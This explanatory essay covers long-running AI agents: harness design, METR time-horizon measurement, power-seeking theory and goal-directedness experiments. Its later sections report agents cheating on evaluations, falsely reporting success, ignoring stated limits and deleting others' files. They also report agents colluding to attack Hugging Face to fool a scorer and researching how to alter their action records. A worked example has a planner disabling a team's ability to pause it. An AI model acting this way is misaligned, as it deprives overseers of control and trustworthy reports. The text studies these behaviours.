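An agent can also drift from its goal. While copying the database, the agent finds and fixes a slow query. It then thinks of a better index, the index requires a change to the code, and by Wednesday the agent is redesigning the database, which nobody asked it to do. Each step makes sense given the one before, so an agent that compared its current work only with its previous step would not notice the drift.

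Agents also report unfinished tasks as complete. For example, an agent moving a website to a new host may report success because the home page loads, even though the contact form has stopped sending messages. False reports of success can mislead researchers as well as users. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing software bugs, came from weak tests or leaked answers rather than real fixes.

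In all three cases the original plan could have been excellent, so scores on planning tests are weak evidence about them. Researchers also know little about why agents fail partway through long tasks. Chen and colleagues first collected 1,419 papers on long tasks, but only 10 mainly concerned how and why performance degrades or how to oversee long-running agents, so they had to search again specifically for such work.

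### What a harness can do

The most basic remedy is for the harness to save state in a file outside the model's context. The file lists finished steps, open questions and decisions, such as "keep the blog archive," and the harness adds it to the prompt at the start of each session. If the agent crashes on Wednesday, it can continue from the file without copying the database again. But it will also act on wrong entries. If it wrote "backup tested" on Tuesday after only creating the backup, it will rely on that note when it deletes the original.

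When the record of the work no longer fits in the context window, the harness can have the model summarize it. Reducing 150,000 tokens to 2,000 discards nearly everything, so to write a good summary the model has to look ahead and predict which details will matter later. A log line showing that the old host sends out invoices every month looks irrelevant while the agent is copying images, but it becomes critical on Friday, when the agent is about to shut that host down.

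Retries work well for failures unrelated to the plan, such as a network timeout, but they can do harm if the first attempt partly worked. If the connection drops while the agent is importing customer orders, running the import again may duplicate the orders that were already imported. A well-designed harness automatically repeats an operation only if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

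A subagent is another copy of the model, or a different model, that gets one piece of the job and its own empty context. The main agent might have one check 4,000 links and report the broken ones, which keeps thousands of results out of the main agent's context. But the subagent has only the information the main agent passed on. If the main agent tells it to "delete unused images" without mentioning the archive, the subagent may delete every image that only the archive uses.

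The agent has to replan if, for example, the new host runs an incompatible database version. But a new plan can drift from the team's original request by quietly dropping a requirement that has become inconvenient. It might leave out the largest tables to finish by Friday. Keeping the original request word for word and checking every new plan against it reduces this risk.

Much of the benefit of dividing a job into stages comes from testing each stage, so that the agent can redo one that fails. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a 100-step job without any repairs succeeds 37 percent of the time. Letting the agent redo the whole job once if it fails raises this to 60 percent. If the job is instead divided into ten stages of ten steps, and the agent can redo each stage once, a stage fails about 9.6 percent of the time and fails twice in a row about 0.9 percent of the time, so the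 whole job succeeds about 91 percent of the time.

This assumes that a test after each stage catches every failure. If the tests miss one failure in ten, the figure falls to about 84 percent. It also assumes that the agent can return to the start of a stage, which the website agent can do on a test server but not after deleting the old host.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has a confusingly similar name to the task horizon, but it measures an agent and not a task, and its unit is human working time. METR produces it as follows:

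1. It assembles self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 1 hour and the other in 4, the task counts as 2 hours long.
3. It has the agent attempt every task several times, and reviews the attempts for cheating.
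4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. A more capable agent has a higher $\alpha$. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success declines each time the task doubles in length. At 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80 percent, the left side is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which gives

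$$t_{80} = \frac{t_{50}}{2^{1.39/\beta}}$$

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent chance on tasks that take 25 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points, with a slope of about 0.56 per doubling of task length, gives GPT-5 a 26 percent chance on a task that takes a person eight hours.

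If GPT-5 had the same 50 percent horizon but failed at a constant rate, as in the 99 percent example, its 80 percent horizon would be 44 minutes and its chance of completing the eight-hour task would be 9 percent. According to METR's curve, GPT-5 does worse than this on short tasks and better on long ones, as one would expect when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

However, the shape of the curve supports only limited conclusions. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of math and programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of results, not an explanation of how reasoning breaks down. Fitting a curve based on exponential decay produced a similar ranking of the models.

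A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so a two-hour horizon doesn't cover everything an experienced employee can do in two hours. METR also wants tasks that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals another problem, so an agent can't reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 one-hour problems.

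### From minutes to a working week

Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 4 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with only a 20 percent chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

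METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Its new task set includes much longer tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, which Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

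A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. That fits the earlier estimate reasonably well. At this rate, 12 hours would grow to 46 in seven months, about the time between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-6 Astra in September. If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would reach about ten working weeks. Chen and colleagues caution against treating the trend as a law, because tasks may not remain comparable across model generations and success on them may not carry over to messier work.

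Time horizons are far shorter at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, before a correction in March, was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 percent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio is about 14 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 for GPT-5 on an older set of tasks. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the years, so the wider gap may be due to chance or to the different tasks. It doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because that would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

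### Why the figures are fragile

Estimates become less certain as agents improve, because few tasks are long enough to challenge the better agents. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the set. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

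The lengths of long tasks are often estimates. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

The treatment of cheating can matter even more, as METR found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

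| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most important long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

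The usual rule makes sense for someone deciding whether to hand over a job, since an agent that gets the right result by a forbidden route hasn't done what it was asked. But it may understate what the model could do if it couldn't cheat, because an attempt that ended in cheating might otherwise have succeeded honestly. (Why a model would cheat is a question about how it pursues goals.)

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian have also questioned the scale. They reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily. A model that improves from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore made much less progress than one that improves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both improvements are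 tenfold.

This affects how to interpret the trend more than whether it exists. Some of the progress since GPT-4's 4-minute horizon was easier than it looked, but today's best models are far beyond the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find that the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty overall. They also note that METR used a value supplied by an expert for 29 percent of the human times because the measured ones were missing or invalid.

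*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's estimates depend on errors in the times humans take to complete tasks. METR treats each time as exact, even if it comes from a few attempts, and ignores the people who failed. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving a range of about 5 to 28 hours for a 12-hour estimate.

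The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The reason is simple. If all the human times are too long by the same factor $c$, every horizon is too long by that factor, and

$$\log_2(cH) = \log_2 c + \log_2 H$$

so on a logarithmic chart every point moves up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler mentions one such possibility that METR's public data can't rule out, which is that METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. Their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

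So the evidence for rapid growth is much better than the evidence for any particular horizon. It is reasonable to plan on agents handling considerably longer tasks next year, but not to assign a model a 35-hour job just because its estimated horizon is 40 hours.

### How much belongs to the model

METR always tests a model inside a harness. It tries several harnesses on a small set of tasks and picks a suitable one, so the time horizon it reports describes the model and harness together.

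The choice of harness can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7 percent in a neutral one, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. If that score also came from the neutral harness, the new model added about 55 percentage points and OpenAI's harness another 37.

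Even the division of credit between model and harness depends on which change is counted first. Suppose an old model completes 40 percent of its jobs in an old harness and 55 percent in a new one, while a new model completes 60 percent in the old harness and 90 percent in the new one. The new model adds 20 points if it is counted first and 35 if it is counted second. Researchers have to test all four combinations to find this out, but developers often change both at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, announced a new model and an updated Codex harness together, and reported that the two made computer tasks 1.9 times as fast on one benchmark. Chen and colleagues consider the division between model and harness one of the most important open problems in measuring long tasks.

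Better models probably account for most of the growth in METR's trend. In January 2026, METR remeasured 14 models using different software and a larger set of tasks. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, whereas the horizon grew about 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. This comparison doesn't show how much a well-designed harness could add, and results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest it could add a lot. A harness can save a decision and enforce a test, but the model still has to identify which decisions are worth saving.

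### Leaving an agent alone

If the website move would take a contractor 40 hours, an agent with a horizon of a working week has roughly even odds of completing it. Using the agent can still save the team time. Suppose it does the move on a test server, and the team takes 4 hours to check the result. Half the time they can use the result, and half the time they discard it and spend 40 hours doing the job themselves. On average they spend $4 + 0.5 \times 40 = 24$ hours, 16 fewer than if they did the job without the agent.

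The calculation holds only if a failed attempt does no damage and the team's check reliably catches it. Otherwise, a 50 percent chance of success is far too low to leave an agent alone with a live system, and even 80 percent is too low if the failures include losing the customer database.

Real work also differs from METR's tasks. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own internal work. For September 2026, it puts the 80 percent horizon implied by benchmarks at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

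The gap is probably smaller than those ratios suggest. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index of other benchmarks, not from METR's measurements, and the figure describes the best model available at the time. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam himself lists. If a quarter of the requests at a company lack necessary information, no agent can succeed 80 percent of the time, however short the tasks are. Still, a ratio of 33 is large enough that such corrections could reduce it a lot without closing the gap, and the team's website is closer to OpenAI's messy internal work than to a self-contained test.

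*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR judged in June that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes failed to follow nuanced instructions, and it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

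A time horizon also doesn't measure how an agent fails. METR's scoring treats an agent that stops partway through a task because it lacks a password the same as one that guesses which database is the old copy and deletes the wrong one, even though the team can fix the first failure with a phone call.

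## Whether better planning makes a system pursue goals

An agent that lacks a password can ask for it or look for another way in. Better planning helps the agent find one. People disagree about whether better planning also makes the agent more inclined to use it, or even gives the agent goals that nobody assigned.

On one view, a planner takes its goal as an input and stops when the task ends. A route finder plans equally well for any destination, and earlier destinations don't affect the new route. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "goal-conditional agent" for a system whose input includes its task. The website agent seems to fit this description, since changing the prompt changes its task and its loop ends when it gives its final answer.

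The opposing view is that a capable planner with a distant goal will adopt subgoals nobody asked for, such as gaining resources or avoiding interruption. This worry is behind proposals to bar developers from building long-term planners.

### How a subgoal gets into a plan

A planner picks the sequence of actions with the highest expected value. If $p$ is a plan and $V$ is the value of the outcome, it chooses

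$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}[V \mid p]$$

If an extra step makes success more likely and has no drawback that $V$ measures, the plan with that step has a higher expected value, so the planner selects it. The formula has no term for whether anyone asked for the step.

Suppose the website agent values only having the site on the new host by Friday, and its plan has a 90 percent chance of success. Part of the risk is that somebody on the team will pause the job. If removing the team's ability to pause the job raises the chance to 94 percent, the planner removes that ability. The same step would help with many other jobs, as would more money, computing power or passwords. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because planners with very different goals converge on the same subgoals.

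Omohundro (2008) made an early and influential version of this argument in *The basic AI drives*. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if their goals looked harmless. He called these tendencies drives because he expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted."

If the agent's value estimate subtracts 0.05 for taking away the team's control, the plan that does so drops from 0.94 to 0.89, so the agent chooses the ordinary plan, which scores 0.90. But a developer has to think to include that deduction, or the model has to learn it.

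The argument also requires a planner that can predict an interruption and act to prevent it. The program that plans the truck's delivery from Paris to London can't, because none of its six states represents someone taking the truck away. With a faster search, it would still deliver the package and stop. A language model can represent managers, passwords and backups, so it can find many more steps that would help prevent an interruption. Better planning can therefore produce unwanted subgoals without changing the goal, but only if the world model can represent those subgoals and the available actions can achieve them.

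### Four possible end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses the idea mathematically. In a small example of the reasoning, an agent stands at a fork. It can reach end state A, B or C by going left, but only D by going right. It stays in whichever end state it reaches.

| If the goal is | The best plan starts by going |
|---|---|
| A | Left |
| B | Left |
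| C | Left |
| D | Right |

If each end state is equally likely to be the goal, the best plan goes left three times in four. The agent knows its goal and has no preference for the left. The probability describes the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know the goal.

The result also holds when there is no single goal state. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. D gets the highest reward in six of them, so going left is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use such rearrangements in their proofs. If one set of options contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

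They define the power of a state as the average value that an optimal agent could get from it across many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

$R$ is a reward function, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest value the agent can achieve from state $s$ under it. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward just for being in $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, D has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The junction on the left has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers, so an agent that goes left is seeking power in this sense.

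The discount rate $\gamma$ connects this result to lookahead. If $\gamma$ is zero, the agent considers only the reward in the next state, so it has no reason to keep its later options open. If every state, including the junction, has a random reward, left and right are then equally likely to be best. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the chance that left is best approaches three in four.

Shutdown resembles D because a switched-off agent can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future will avoid such a state if it has several alternatives. In their example of the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions have nothing to do with the game's score, but maximizing them still involves staying alive, because a living player can reach thousands of situations, while death leads only to "game over."

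### Which goals are typical, and which planners are optimal

The proof counts possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they choose D nine times in ten, the best plan goes right nine times in ten. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Some goals clearly discourage it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

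A deadline also limits how long an unwanted subgoal is useful. If the website agent's goal is to finish by Friday, it gains nothing from still having the passwords on Saturday. But it may still gain from preventing a pause on Thursday, and the deadline doesn't limit how much damage it can do before Friday.

Another objection is that trained models may not resemble optimal planners. The theorems by Turner and colleagues apply to optimal policies in a world with finitely many states, all observable by the agent. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalize. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to nearly optimal policies. In the example, the junction offers 3/4 and D offers 1/2, so an agent that falls less than 1/4 short of the best possible value still does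 better, on average, from the junction.

This extension helps only if a language model comes close to maximizing something. Models learn to imitate text and then to earn rewards in training, and neither process guarantees that they will weigh every available action by its expected value. The theorems depend on the structure of the choices and don't assume ambition, so they are a good reply to some skeptics who think the whole worry comes from attributing human ambition to machines. But the theorems describe what would be best for a given goal, so we need experiments to find out what trained models do.

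### Three ways of having a goal

People use "goal" for at least three things, which have different causes and call for different tests:

| Kind of goal | What keeps it in place | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | The prompt | Change the prompt and see whether the behavior changes with it |
| Sustained goal | The prompt, together with the agent's context and notes | Distract or interrupt the agent and see whether it returns to the job |
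| Trained preference | The model's weights | Give the model unrelated jobs and see whether it keeps favoring the same outcome, even at a cost to those jobs |

"Move the website by Friday" is an assigned goal. If the agent is still working toward it on Thursday, after hundreds of tool results, it has sustained the goal. A trained preference doesn't have to be mentioned in any prompt. It might be a tendency to give short answers, to get tests to pass or, in the case that worries people most, to keep itself running.

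An agent can adopt a harmful subgoal even if its only goal is the one it was assigned. For example, an agent told to launch a website by Friday might block an attempt to pause it because a pause could make it miss the deadline. Once the site is live, it would have no reason to keep blocking pauses. The same aim would persist across unrelated jobs only if training had given the model a preference for it, or if something outside the model carried it from one job to the next.

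### How fully models use their abilities

Everitt and colleagues measured how far models use their abilities toward an assigned goal. They compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R$ is the return, or total reward. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, even if they are weak, and 0 means that it did no better than random actions. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices produce a 15-centimeter tower on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would produce 17 centimeters, and the model's towers average 16.2. Its goal-directedness is $(16.2 - 15)/(17 - 15) = 0.6$.

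The tests used a version of Blocksworld with three to five blocks of different heights. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error, so it needed several to get a good estimate. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build those towers, while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these elements.

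To estimate how well the model would perform if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each ability separately. For example, they asked the model only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it measured as carefully as it did in that test.

In tests run in March and April 2025, most of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but did not do so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

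Goal-directedness differed from ability. GPT-4o built a specified set of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across the tasks, which suggests that it is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

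These results count against the idea that a more able planner automatically pursues its goal harder. However, the models are old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often invented the program's responses. A model can also score low for reasons other than weak pursuit. For example, its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and that preference would compete with the goal in the prompt. The study measured only pursuit of the assigned goal, so it doesn't show how strongly a model pursues any other.

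### A useful key and a useless one

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behavior with probes of a model's activations. They placed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in simple grid mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time until it reached the goal square or ran out of moves.

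The model made an optimal move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that its moves depended on the goal and the walls rather than on a fixed tendency such as moving right.

The researchers then blocked the way with a locked door, so the model had to fetch a key first, which is a harmless instrumental subgoal. The model succeeded in all 100 runs.

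With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of its mistaken moves, 75 percent were toward the key, although some of those would have happened by chance. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key.

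Arghal and colleagues suspect that the prompt's goal competed with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. So an action that looks like a planned subgoal can come from habit. One way to check is to make the action useless and see whether the agent still takes it. The same test could help explain why an agent collects passwords.

Probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, usually placing the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Many of its mistakes may therefore have come from a bad map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. The probes also found traces of a plan. Before the model had written any reasoning, a decoder predicted its next five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses.

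As with rhymes, decoding a map or a plan from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Changing the activations in a single layer at the tokens the probes had read did not change the model's moves. Changing them in all layers did, but only at the grid's tokens or just before the model wrote its move. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the decoded map guides the model's behavior.

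### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In these experiments, models mostly fell short of their goals. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI allowed researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' reasoning and messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

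OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

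This closely fits the argument about instrumental subgoals. The agents' task was to pass a test. They tried to pass it by fooling the scorer, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked, and they expected to find clues at Hugging Face. Nobody had asked for any of these subgoals. The agents also recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, so a simple misunderstanding of the rules can't explain it.

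According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Reece (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. This may be the most direct evidence that more planning can lead to more extreme pursuit of a goal. But an agent with an impossible task will also reason for longer because nothing works, so the difficulty of the task may explain both the longer reasoning and the riskier strategies. An internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent" was behind most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent.

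Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found some of the behavior more worrying than a determined attempt to pass a test. Her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and agents that helped others with no benefit to themselves. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, for which communicating and hiding information were useful.

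The reader's explanation accounts for most of the attack but not all of the cooperation. Some agents that took risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Others helped even though doing so could not raise their own scores. They may have had a trained tendency to be helpful, or a more general tendency to make tests pass, regardless of whose they were.

The group's project also outlasted some of the agents that worked on it. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. A group of agents can therefore keep pursuing an aim after one member's task ends, because members can pass the aim on in written messages, even if no model has a lasting preference for it.

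There is little sign, however, that the agents had goals beyond the test. Their activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended and the attack had produced nothing useful for fooling the scorer. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, but they did this to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Cotra agrees that they weren't pursuing a long-term plan, though she thinks they could easily have hidden their work from people if they had focused on that. The investigation covered little more than a week in July, so it can't rule out other behavior before or after.

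### How often models cheat

Most cheating is less dramatic. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

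One of the strongest public models has the lowest rate of cheating, whereas the strongest models should cheat most if better planning by itself made models pursue tasks by forbidden means. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, though every model tried to cheat on some of the cybersecurity tasks. AISI concludes that the details of training strongly affect how much a model cheats.

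Cheating could become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant, because a better planner can find more damaging ways to cheat. In one AISI test, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt failed because those systems were secure.

Stricter instructions can reduce cheating, which suggests that some of it comes from how a model interprets its assignment. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and stricter instructions made four models cheat more.

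An agent's behavior also depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no examples to copy, where 70 percent of these agents cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen a cheat. This helps explain how a message board could draw in hundreds of agents. It also makes it hard to infer a stable preference from one incident, since the same model can behave very differently depending on what it has just read.

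### Over-pursuit and lasting goals

In everyday use, agents also often seem to do too much to finish a task. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier labeled 43.4 percent of them as overeagerness, the largest category. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

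METR's findings show the difference between over-pursuit and lasting goals most clearly. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to. However, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack came later and was far more serious, but its main purpose was still to pass a test.

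The evidence that models over-pursue assigned tasks is therefore strong. It also suggests that some models have a trained preference for high scores or finished tasks, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often when METR measured its time horizon. Such a preference would persist from one task to the next, but a model could have it without planning for anything beyond the current task.

A preference for passing tests might still develop into something worse. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The absence of known attempts to gain long-term power is only moderately reassuring, because an agent with that aim would have a reason to hide it.

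An agent would give better evidence of a lasting goal if it pursued the same outcome across unrelated jobs, even though this harmed its work on them and couldn't raise its score. Suppose the website agent secretly keeps a password it no longer needs after the move. That could be a habit, like picking up the useless key. It would be much more worrying if agents built on the same model kept passwords on many different jobs, did so mainly where the passwords could help them avoid shutdown, and stopped when the passwords couldn't help.

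## What people still have to supply

An agent with no goals of its own needs people for more than its first instruction. In the website move, someone has to choose the goal, state limits on how the agent may reach it, judge whether the work is good enough, approve steps that could do lasting harm, and change the approach when the plan isn't working. Agents can now do some of this themselves, but they are much better at some parts than others.

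### Choosing the goal

Someone has to tell a planner which outcomes are valuable, or it has to guess. For example, lookahead can't determine whether the team would rather miss the Friday deadline or lose a day of customer email, so the agent has to ask or infer the answer from what it knows about the team.

Researchers have little direct evidence about how well agents choose goals, because nearly every test starts after a person has chosen one. Once given a broad question, agents do reasonably well at turning it into specific things to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers.

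Agents have more trouble deciding what should count as success. Claude Mythos 5 had this problem on METR's open-ended research task, and METR found that it also made poor choices about which information to prioritize. The website agent could make a similar mistake by trying to make every page load, which is easy to measure, when the team mainly cares about not losing orders.

### Stating limits

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to have AI tools review their drafts, and how long the paper could be. The agents ignored these rules, and both papers broke the conference's technical requirements for submission. The agents had six days and \$3,000 of model usage for each project. They could check their spending at any time and were encouraged to use the whole budget, but they left more than half of the money unspent.

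A harness can enforce some limits without relying on the model. It can reject a paper that is too long, or cut off the website agent's access on Friday at 6 p.m. A rule such as "don't make the result look better than it is" is much harder to enforce, because a program can't easily tell when an agent has broken it.

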